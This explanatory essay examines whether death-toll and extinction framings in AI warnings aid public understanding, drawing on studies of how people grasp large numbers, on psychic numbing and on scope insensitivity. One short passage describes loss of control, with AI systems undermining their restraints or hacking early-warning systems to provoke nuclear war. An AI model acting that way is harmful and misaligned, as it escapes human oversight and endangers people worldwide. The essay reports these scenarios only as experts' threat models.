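# Do Large-Number Framings Help or Hurt Public Understanding of AI Catastrophe?

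## What large-number messages about AI say, and what would count as helping

In risk communication, framing is the choice of how to present a danger. A speaker can describe the same hazard by its likelihood, the number of people it might kill, the story of a single victim, or a comparison to a disaster the audience already knows. Warnings about AI heavily emphasize scale. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and campaigners have told the public that AI could kill hundreds of millions of people, a billion, or everyone alive, and some have compared the danger to nuclear war. They want listeners to see how much is at stake. Much of the evidence on whether listeners do comes from research on charity appeals, climate change and war, because experiments on AI warnings are newer and fewer.

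### Three warnings

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories want the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that threaten whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

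The sentence is an example of totality framing, which presents a risk as the death of everyone without giving a number. It also makes weak use of historical comparison, which likens a risk to a known catastrophe or atrocity, such as Hiroshima, a pandemic or a genocide. The signatories list AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a matter for governments to attend to, but they do not claim that the dangers are equally large. The headline of the press release made a stronger comparison, describing a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

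The second warning is a book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. They write that if any group builds such a system with methods like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. This is totality framing with no comparison. Unlike the 2023 statement, the title also implies a probability, because it treats everyone's death as virtually certain once anyone builds superintelligence.

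Large-number framing describes a risk by the number of people it could kill. The clearest recent example comes from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who told the television programme *Meet the Press* in September 2026 that AI is "powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two days later Gates told a *New York Times* podcast that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill "hundreds of millions", and that it "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". Real messages often mix counts and comparisons like this, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which part influenced people.

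Gates's claim also changed as others reported it. In the interview, he said that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%". Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, quoted that remark but opened the article with Gates foreseeing a future in which AI wipes out humanity, the outcome he had called hard to reach. Bolt (2026), in *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths*, changed "a billion" to "billions", while the article's web address has "millions". With a little over eight billion people in the world, a billion deaths would be about one person in eight, and a few million would be fewer than one in a thousand. These changes may be ordinary carelessness, but they may also suggest that many readers understand figures of this size as "very many".

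### How AI could kill on this scale

People who give such warnings have two main routes to catastrophe in mind. One is misuse, and the usual example is a biological weapon. Gates argues that small groups can now use AI to design a pathogen worse than smallpox, work that once took the resources of a state. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. By November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited a newer expert consensus that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs.

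The other route is loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", either because people gradually hand control over or because the systems actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them. This could cause deaths in many ways. In Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), for instance, a computer scientist describes AI hacking early warning systems and so convincing people to start a nuclear war.

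Some experts accept that AI could kill a great many people but doubt that it could kill everyone. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. His team found, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, that extinction by AI is possible but extremely difficult to bring about. The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI that had taken control could take its time killing the remaining people.

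This dispute complicates the study of messages because replacing "a billion" with "everyone" changes the claim as well as the wording, and some readers will believe only one of the two claims. If readers react differently to the two versions, the reason may be believability alone rather than the size of the toll.

### What "help" and "hurt" can mean

A message can affect its audience in at least six relevant ways, and researchers would measure each with a different kind of question.

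| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Grasp of magnitude | How many times larger is a toll of a billion than a toll of a million? |
| Estimate of probability | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century? |
| Concern | How worried are you about this, from 0 to 10? |
| Issue priority | Where does AI rank among the problems facing the country? |
| Policy support | Would you back a law requiring safety tests before release? |
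| Action | Did you sign, donate, or write to your representative? |

People can be concerned about AI without treating it as a priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that in various polls around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when the same team surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. An advocate who looked only at the 60 percent figure would have badly misjudged how much priority the public gave AI.

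An invented case shows how one message can raise someone's worry about AI but make her less willing to act. A commuter rates her worry about AI at 3 out of 10, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, and would sign a petition for safety testing. Then she sees a poster with the words "AI could kill eight billion people". Her worry rises to 6, but her estimate of the chance stays at 5 percent. She no longer wants to sign the petition, because it seems silly to her against a danger that large. Whether the poster helped therefore depends on whether the goal was to raise worry or to gather signatures. In either case she has learned very little, since she would still guess that a billion is a hundred times larger than a million (it is a thousand times larger) and could not explain how AI might kill anyone.

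The commuter is more alarmed but not better informed. Persuasion, which moves people toward the speaker's position, differs from understanding, which gives them a more accurate picture, including the parts that do not suit the speaker. People who issue warnings have had both aims. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described an aim of understanding when he told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that his organisation released the 2023 statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Yudkowsky and Soares hope to rally decision-makers and ordinary people, and Trippenbach and colleagues judge messages by how well they mobilise people. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a quarrel between advocates who prefer moderate warnings and those at MIRI who prefer blunt ones. Each camp thinks its own approach is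 also better public relations. Either could be right about that without improving the public's understanding.

Researchers can score beliefs about the magnitude of a danger, because questions about magnitude have right answers. An advocate therefore has some grounds for arguing that, if the danger is real, a public that fears it more is closer to the truth. Beliefs about probability are much harder to score. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as the default outcome. Because experts disagree this much, nobody can say whether a listener who moves from 20 to 40 percent has become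 more or less accurate. Researchers can check other things, such as whether the listener knows that experts disagree, can tell misuse from loss of control, or can say what a proposed law would do. A message might even inform people while reducing their fear, since someone who had assumed that nearly all researchers expect extinction would worry less after reading those survey figures.

### How researchers test a message

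In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions after that. Eighty-nine people answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority, in the exact wording of the 2023 statement, rose from 93 to 96 percent. Confidence in the probability estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had heard little about the subject before. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign of greater clarity. But the survey didn't test what anyone had understood, and an hour with a fluent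 speaker can make people more confident for other reasons.

Attendees also chose to come to a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have given higher answers because they felt the occasion called for them. The study's most serious limit is that it had no control group, meaning a comparable set of people who answer the same questions without receiving the message. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of sitting in that room and answering the same question twice.

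A survey experiment deals with much of this. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages, or to a control group that reads something neutral or nothing, and then compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, so a clear difference in their answers suggests that the message caused it. One weakness is that most survey experiments record what people report a few minutes after reading a paragraph, and people who say they intend to write to a senator may not do it.

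The size of a difference matters as well as its existence. Suppose that the control group's average concern is 5.0 on a ten-point scale and the average in the group that read the warning is 5.5. Suppose also that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 2.5. A common measure of effect size divides the difference by that spread:

(5.5 − 5.0) / 2.5 = 0.2

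By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the warning is more concerned than about 58 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if the warning had no effect. With 100 people in each group, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance in who was assigned to which group. With 1,000 in each, it almost certainly would not be, but it would be just as small. A "statistically significant" result is therefore one that chance is unlikely to explain, and it may still be too small to matter.

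Chance can also mislead when a team measures several outcomes. If the team measures six separate outcomes and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, it has roughly a 26 percent risk of at least one false alarm. If it then writes up only the outcome that "worked", readers cannot tell that it measured five others. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect the data, so that anyone can compare the plan with the paper.

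Publication bias causes the same problem across a whole field. Journals prefer striking results, and researchers often leave null results unpublished. If twenty teams test a useless message, one of them will probably find an apparent effect, and if only that team publishes, the message looks proven. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can also overstate an effect if the unpublished studies found little or none. The remedy is replication, which means running the study again with new participants, preferably many more of them. Several well-known findings about victims and numbers come from small early experiments, so it matters a lot whether anyone has repeated them and what the results were.

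Responses to large numbers can depend on whether a study uses separate evaluation, in which a person judges one case alone, or joint evaluation, in which a person judges two or more side by side. If one group rates how bad an AI-made epidemic with a million deaths would be, and a second group rates one with a billion, the two average ratings may be close because neither group has another number for comparison. A third group that rates both epidemics can see the thousandfold difference. Neither procedure is correct in general. People who read a headline about a billion deaths mostly judge it alone, whereas a pollster who asks them to rank AI against war and unemployment is asking for a joint judgment. The 2023 statement includes its own comparison by naming pandemics and nuclear war.

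## How people read numbers in the millions and billions

Putting two death tolls side by side helps only readers who know how far apart they are. Most adults probably know that a billion is a thousand million, but applying that fact while reading a news story is harder. Psychologists have tested how well people apply it, mostly with plain numbers and sums of money rather than deaths.

### Where a million goes on the line

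In a common test, researchers label the left end of a number line "1 thousand" and the right end "1 billion", then ask people to mark where other numbers belong. On a line one metre long, a million belongs about a millimetre from the left end.

David Landy, a psychologist then at Indiana University, and his colleagues Silbert and Goldin published two experiments on large numbers in 2013. According to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, about half of the participants placed the numbers fairly well on a number line. About 35 percent mistakenly spaced "million", "billion" and "trillion" equally, which puts a million near the middle of a line from a thousand to a billion. These people still did well within each stretch of the line, and knew that 800 million is far more than 2 million. But many participants treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical, since both are close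 to the billion mark. Writing out the zeros helped no more than using the words.

Someone who puts a million halfway to a billion on a number line treats a billion as about twice a million. Ten million would fall just past the middle of that line, so a disaster with ten million deaths would look about half as large as one with a billion, when it is actually a hundredth as large. The same mistake could make a measure that saved ten million people out of a threatened billion seem to solve half the problem. Landy's team found something like this with imaginary geopolitical scenarios, where people who spaced the number words equally tended to be more optimistic about strategies that would achieve very little.

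Size alone may not explain why people misplace large numbers on a number line. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, participants placed numbers in the millions as accurately as smaller ones, on a line that stopped at 100 million. They may have simplified the task by mentally crossing out the zeros. The lines in Landy's studies ran up to a billion, so people had to cross from one number word to the next. The results of *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception* fit the idea that this crossing causes errors, since students missed the right spot by an average of about 12 millimetres at the million scale and about 23 at the billion scale.

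The same study gives some evidence that people can learn to do better. Students who did an exercise with feedback on their answers reduced their error at the billion scale to roughly its level at the million scale, while students who only worked with a visual display of the scale did no better than the control group. *Knowledge on the line* (Chesney and Matthews, 2013) reports that adults placed numbers badly over ranges they normally handle well when the numbers were written in unfamiliar formats. A badly placed mark may therefore reflect uncertainty about the notation rather than a distorted sense of quantity.

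### Budgets in the billions

Marking a line is an artificial task, and a better test is whether people's judgments reflect the difference between large numbers. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) tested this with American government spending in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*. In their first experiment, 392 people each read about one Covid-19 relief measure and rated from 0 to 100 how well it would address the economic damage. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about a payment to each taxpayer of either $1,200 or $24,000. In both cases the larger sum was twenty times the smaller.

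Going from $1,200 to $24,000 raised the average rating by about 36 points, while going from $100 billion to $2 trillion raised it by only about 10. This is hard to explain with a popular theory that the mind stores numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, so that equal ratios feel equally large. Both increases are twentyfold, so under that theory they should be equally noticeable. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that the mind compresses large numbers even more than a logarithm would, or that its impressions of them become blurrier faster than the numbers grow.

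But a $24,000 cheque differs from a national budget in more than size, because readers know what the cheque would buy and may imagine receiving it. The later experiments dealt with this by describing the same programmes in two ways. About 400 people saw the costs of eight government programmes for three seconds each, then ranked them from memory, with a $5 bonus for a perfect ranking. Half saw national totals, such as $3 billion, and half saw the cost per person, such as $10. Guessing would put about 14 of the 28 possible pairs of programmes in the right order. People who saw national totals got an average of 17.9 pairs right, and those who saw costs per person got 19.2.

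The team then repeated the test with a deliberately unfamiliar unit, the "capitol dome", worth $20 million, their estimate of the cost of materials for the dome of the US Capitol. People who saw costs in domes got 19.9 pairs right, against 18.3 for those who saw national totals. This suggests that the improvement came from the smaller numbers rather than from familiarity or self-interest. In a last experiment, people chose which of two programmes to fund, and the team designed half of the pairs to be equivalent except in price. Participants picked the cheaper programme 69 percent of the time when they saw costs per person and 63 percent of the time when they saw national totals.

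These gains are small by the usual convention, between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations in the two ranking tests, and they concern money. The same arithmetic works for deaths, since a billion deaths is a thousand cities of a million people each, but whether it would help readers judge a death toll more accurately is untested.

### A number with nothing to compare it to

The relief packages also illustrate evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell whether a value is high or low. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, proposed the evaluability hypothesis in 1996 to explain why people can prefer one of two options when they compare them side by side but the other when they judge each alone. When people judge an option alone, a number that is hard to evaluate has little influence because they have no reference point for it. Someone who learns that a country's hospitals have 90,000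 beds can't say whether that is plenty, but the number becomes alarming once they learn that a neighbour of the same size has 300,000.

Most people have reference points for $24,000, such as a salary or the price of a car, but few have any for $2 trillion. Comparing large amounts with one another should therefore make people more sensitive to size, as Boyce-Jacino and colleagues expected, but it doesn't fully make up for the difficulty of telling such numbers apart. Participants in their ranking and funding experiments could compare programmes, and smaller units still improved their answers.

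"Eight billion deaths" may well be easier to understand than "a billion deaths", although only for readers who recognise eight billion as the world's population. They can translate it at once into "everyone" without any feel for billions. To see that a billion deaths means about one person in eight, a reader has to remember the population and do the division.

Understanding a number is also different from reacting to it. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, asked separate groups to rate the size of the bare numbers 10, 100 and 1,000 on an 11-point scale. Ratings for 1,000 were about two points higher than ratings for 100 in one experiment and 1.6 points higher in another. Yet in the same experiments, a disease forecast to kill 1,000 people in the participants' own community frightened them no more than one forecast to kill 100. A weak response to a death toll is therefore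 poor evidence that someone has misread the number.

### Putting numbers into familiar terms

When readers lack a reference point, writers can add a sentence that supplies one, which researchers at Microsoft call a "perspective". In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) asked online workers to write perspectives for numbers in news articles, then tested some of the perspectives in three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people. One perspective, for example, was that the almost 300 million firearms Americans own amount to about one for every person in the United States. The perspectives "substantially" improved people's ability to recall numbers they had read, estimate numbers they had not seen, and detect altered figures.

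Figures in AI warnings can change as others report them, as Gates's did, so it matters whether readers notice. A reader who had seen "a billion, or one person in eight" could have caught the change.

In *To Put That in Perspective*, Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) tested what makes one comparison better than another in experiments with over 1,000 people. Comparing the areas and populations of countries with those of US states improved comprehension, and the benefits lasted six weeks. Familiar states and simple multipliers worked best, even when they made the comparison somewhat less accurate. According to Microsoft, for example, Americans grasp Pakistan's size more easily as roughly twice California's than as five times Georgia's, although the second is closer. Ten is a poor multiplier, according to Decision Science News (2018), a blog by one of the researchers, who finds this strange.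 Some of the improvement in estimation is unsurprising, because telling people that Poland's population is about as large as California's gives them much of the answer.

Rounding also helps. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) reports an experiment in which people who read news stories with rounded figures later came closer to the precise values than people who had read the precise values. "About 8 billion" may therefore leave readers with a more accurate memory than a ten-digit figure.

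Readers do not always want a large number put in perspective. In *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) asked 62 people to act as editors and decide whether to add one of three perspectives to sentences containing dollar amounts. They added none 35 percent of the time, and in a follow-up study one participant complained that the examples "just complicate things". Amounts per person and comparisons that a computer model had matched to the topic were equally popular, at 24 percent each, and amounts per person became more popular as the sums grew. These choices show what people would print, which may differ from what they would understand best. People also had more trouble thinking of familiar references for extreme numbers, where readers most need them.

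Time is one of the few everyday scales that covers both millions and billions. The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Nautilus that a million seconds is nearly 12 days and a billion seconds almost 32 years. Eight billion seconds is about 250 years. The comparison makes the ratio between the numbers clear, but a reader could understand it perfectly and still have no clearer idea of what a billion deaths would mean.

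### One risk, several descriptions

The figures in AI warnings are even harder to understand because they often combine a death toll with a probability. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance, over the next ten years, of an event that kills all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, and that otherwise nobody dies from it. Now suppose the chance is 10 percent instead. Both probabilities are only examples for the arithmetic, not forecasts or measures of what the public believes.

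| Description | 1 percent chance | 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 820 million |
| One person's chance of dying this way | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The same chance per year | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 95 |
| Compared with the yearly risk of dying in a road crash | about 7 times as high | about 70 times as high |

Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the toll:

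0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million

0.10 × 8.2 billion = 820 million

A 1 percent chance that all 8.2 billion people die can be stated as 82 million expected deaths. This framing makes clear that a small chance of an enormous loss can be a large risk, and that a 10 percent chance is ten times worse than a 1 percent chance. The usual objection is that either nobody dies or everyone does, so 82 million deaths is not a possible outcome. An expected value is an average over many repetitions. If a hundred worlds each ran a 1 percent risk, about one would be lost, and the average would be 82 million deaths per world, but there is only one world. Someone who hears "82 million expected deaths" may picture 82 million people dead and more than eight billion survivors, when the speaker means a 1 percent chance that everyone dies.

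The defence of a figure like 82 million expected deaths is that it is a tool for making choices, not a forecast. An official with a limited budget has to compare very different policies. Cutting the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would reduce expected deaths by 8.2 million, which the official can compare with a vaccine programme that would save eight million people for certain. That seems reasonable, but it treats every death as equal and gives no extra weight to losing everyone at once, including all the people who might have lived later. People who think extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths will find 82 million far too low, while those who would rather save eight million people for certain than take a gamble with the same average will think the comparison favours the gamble too much. More careful calculation won't settle this disagreement because it is about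 values.

The number-word problem also affects how people read expected deaths. If the chance of human extinction rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, expected deaths rise from 82 million to 820 million. If the chance then rises to certainty, they reach 8.2 billion. The second rise adds ten times as many expected deaths as the first. But to a reader who treats number words such as "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced, the first rise would look about four times as large as the second, because it covers most of the distance between those two words while the second covers less than a fifth of that distance.

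Stating the risk as a personal chance of 1 in 100 avoids large numbers and answers the question many readers will ask first, but it leaves out everyone else. Suppose a disease were certain to spread and kill one person in every hundred at random. Each person's chance of dying would be 1 in 100 and expected deaths would be 82 million, the same as for a 1 percent chance of extinction, even though about 99 percent of humanity would survive the disease.

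Comparing the risk with road crashes supplies the missing reference point. The World Health Organization estimates that crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or about one person in 6,800. If the imagined event has a 1 percent chance of happening over ten years and the risk is constant, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. If the same 1 percent were spread over a century, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 10,000, which is lower than the risk from road crashes. A speaker who wants to alarm or calm people can do so just by choosing the period.

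The comparison also mixes two kinds of number. Road deaths come from yearly records, whereas a probability of extinction is someone's judgment about an event with no past cases. A familiar hazard may also make the unfamiliar one seem tolerable. Chicago Booth's *The Big Problem Paradox* describes research in which people who considered how common a contaminant was in tap water thought it less likely to make a family ill, apparently because they assumed that something so widespread must be safe. The effect disappeared when they imagined a poor community, where they did not take safety for granted. Road crashes differ from contaminated water, but people do accept them as part of ordinary life.

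A speaker can also describe the risk without converting it, by saying that in 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies from this, and in the remaining case everyone does. That wording shows that the outcome is all-or-nothing and doesn't require a sense of how large a billion is. But it doesn't help people decide whether 1 in 100 is a lot.

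## Psychic numbing: why concern does not grow in step with the death toll

Even people who understand large numbers may feel much the same about a million deaths as about a billion. Psychologists call this psychic numbing, in which feeling grows more slowly than the number of deaths or stops growing. If it applies to AI warnings, an advocate who replaces "a million deaths" with "a billion deaths" gains little extra concern.

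### From Hiroshima to a curve

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton introduced the term "psychic numbing" in *Death in Life*, his 1967 book about the survivors of Hiroshima, who said they had very quickly "ceased to feel". He was describing a defence against horror at close range, which allowed rescue workers to keep going. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, later used the term to describe how large, distant losses arouse little feeling in the first place.

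Slovic set out this idea in a 2007 paper on genocide, *If I look at the mass I will never act*, to explain why decent people had repeatedly ignored mass murder, such as the killing of about 800,000 people in Rwanda in 100 days. He argues that feelings move people to help, and statistics arouse few feelings. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but talked impersonally about nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

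The paper compares several curves for the value, V, that people place on saving N lives. If every life counts equally, the curve is a straight line, V = N. Slovic also sees a case for a line that bends upward, because a loss large enough to destroy a whole community is worse than the sum of its deaths. Both are accounts of how people ought to value lives. To describe how people actually value them, he proposes a curve that rises ever more slowly:

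V = N^a, with a between 0 and 1

The formula comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on the strength of a stimulus. In some studies of brightness the exponent is about 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If the same exponent applied to deaths, the response to two death tolls would be:

1,000,000^0.5 = 1,000

1,000,000,000^0.5 ≈ 31,600

A thousand times as many deaths would produce a response about 32 times as strong. On the same curve, a loss adds less to the response when it comes on top of a larger one. A million deaths would score 1,000 by themselves, but would add only about 16 if they came after the first billion.

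The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite an earlier experiment on how large people judged the death tolls of wars to be, which gave an exponent of 0.32. (They add that a war with nine times the deaths seemed about three times as large. An exponent of 0.32 actually implies about twice as large.)

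| Exponent | Response to 1 billion deaths compared with 1 million | Response to 8.2 billion deaths compared with 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every life counts equally) | 1,000 times | 8.2 times |
| 0.5 (illustration) | 32 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.32 (deaths in wars) | 9 times | 2 times |

The exponent also depends on how the losses are presented. When the researchers in the war experiment gave the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, it rose to 0.99, which gives an almost straight line. Smaller numbers may have helped, as they did when people ranked government programmes by cost per person.

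In Slovic's other descriptive curve, feeling is strongest for a single victim, starts to decline at two, and collapses at some larger number. He based the curve mainly on experiments on donations to one or several children in need.

### The same 4,500 lives

Fetherstonhaugh and his co-authors tested the diminishing curve by asking people to value the same rescue in disasters of different sizes. In the summer of 1994, more than a million Rwandans had fled to Zaire, where cholera was spreading in the camps. Fifty-four American students imagined that they were officials choosing between aid programmes. Two programmes would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Rather than comparing these two directly, the students compared each with a road-building programme and a jobs programme, rating their preference from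 −6 (strongly against the refugee programme) to +6 (strongly for it).

The small-camp programme scored 0.45 on average and the large-camp programme −0.20. When asked directly, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all of them understood that both programmes would save the same number.

The diminishing curve can produce this result. Suppose that everyone in each camp is at risk and that the exponent is 0.5. Then the value of saving 4,500 people is the response to the whole camp minus the response to those still in danger afterwards:

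Small camp: √11,000 − √6,500 ≈ 24

Large camp: √250,000 − √245,500 ≈ 4.5

The rescue seems about five times as valuable in the small camp, but the response to the overall danger is still much greater for the large camp, at 500 against about 105. A person can therefore care more about the larger disaster and still be less impressed by a rescue that deals with only a small part of it. This suggests that when AI warnings cite eight billion possible deaths, a safety measure that would prevent ten million may look feeble.

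A second experiment, with 162 students, gave a stronger result. Each student considered whether to send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane 93 percent of the time for small camps and 59 percent for large ones. These figures leave out the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp, because that belief would justify preferring small camps.

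Students in the second experiment may just have reacted to percentages, which is a simpler explanation than a curve of feeling. The scenarios gave the share of each camp's need that the plane would meet, and the plane raised that share by 45 percentage points in a small camp but by only 2 in a large one. Slovic describes another experiment in which students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98 percent of 150 lives than to one that would save 150 lives. Even saving 85 percent of the 150 won more support. A curve that rises with the number of lives can't explain a preference for saving fewer. The likelier reason is evaluability, since 98 percent is obviously a high score and "150 lives" is hard to judge alone.

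Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the plane and refugee experiments with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment replicated twice, once with an effect slightly larger than the original and once with a much smaller one. The experiment with 4,500 refugees reversed in all three attempts, with people preferring to save lives in the larger camp. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the way people compared the programmes. Whatever the reason, advocates should stop using the refugee experiment, the best-known example of numbing, as proof.

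### Birds in oil ponds

Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to put a price on environmental damage. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups of Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The study became the standard example of scope insensitivity, which means judging or valuing problems of very different sizes nearly the same.

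Exxon paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when large sums depended on whether courts would trust surveys of this kind. Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on the State of Alaska's own survey of the spill, defended the method. In a 1997 review he listed more than thirty studies that had given separate groups problems of different sizes, and in most of them people were willing to pay more to deal with the larger problem. Critics also faulted the bird survey for telling respondents that the birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, because someone who paid attention to those phrases would have seen three small problems of roughly the same size.

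Carson's work is good evidence that people don't ignore scale altogether. It doesn't show that they will pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, but they have no reason to. A household has a limited budget, and it may reasonably care more about keeping some birds than about adding to a large flock. This reasoning is harder to apply to human deaths, because few people would say that the last thousand victims of a disaster matter less than the first thousand.

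### Measuring against remembered disasters

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed an explanation for the diminishing sensitivity that Slovic's curve describes in their 2009 paper, *Distributions of observed death tolls govern sensitivity to human fatalities*. They think people have no fixed inner scale for deaths. Instead, someone who hears of a disaster thinks of others, from the news or from memory, and judges the new one by how many of those had lower death tolls.

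Suppose a person remembers ten events, with 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 25, 80, 500, 9,000 and 230,000 deaths. An accident with 5 deaths is worse than three of them, and one with 50 is worse than six, so 45 extra deaths move the event up three places. A disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than eight, and one with 100,000 is worse than nine, so 99,000 extra deaths move it up only one place. This invented list has many small tolls and few large ones, as the real world does. According to the British Academy's account of the model, people become highly sensitive to differences between small tolls and insensitive to differences between large ones because most deadly events kill very few people.

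Olivola and Sagara tested the idea with choices between risks. If 200 deaths don't feel twice as bad as 100, a person should prefer an even chance of 200 deaths or none to the certainty of 100 deaths. People generally do. But changing the mix of death tolls that participants saw beforehand changed their choices. People in countries where disasters with many deaths are more common were also less inclined to gamble. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of countries, because countries differ in many other ways.

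If people judge a death toll only by its rank among events they remember, their response to AI warnings should stop growing once the toll exceeds the worst event they can recall. Under Slovic's formula, V = N^a, it keeps growing slowly. A disaster with a million deaths is already worse than all ten events on the imagined list, so one with a billion ranks no higher. Someone who also remembers the Second World War has an example in the tens of millions, but nobody has one in the billions. An experiment comparing responses to a hundred million deaths and a billion could test which prediction is right.

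### A nuclear strike with 100,000 or 2 million deaths

The closest test of how people weigh mass death in a policy judgment comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), Americans read a mock news story about a war with Iran in which a ground invasion had stalled. The president could continue the invasion, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million.

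The results depended on the question. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), 55.6 percent preferred the strike to the invasion when the strike would kill 100,000 people, and 47.7 percent when it would kill 2 million. But when the survey asked whether they would approve if the president ordered the strike anyway, just over 59 percent said yes in both groups. Scott Sagan told a Harvard audience that the lack of a drop was "statistically insignificant, but politically, I think, very significant" (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). The eight-point fall in preference suggests that Americans were not completely indifferent to the number of dead, although it is a small change for twenty times as many deaths. Quoting only the approval figures would hide this.

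In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 444 people. Approval was much lower overall but again almost the same for both death tolls, at 34.5 percent for 100,000 deaths and 33.9 percent for 2 million. Each group had only about 220 people, so the experiment could have missed a real drop of up to about nine points.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a larger study by Slovic and his colleagues, surveyed 2,957 Americans and varied the expected American losses as well as the Iranian ones. Across all versions, 31.6 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war, and 27.6 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million. With nearly 1,500 people in each group, the four-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

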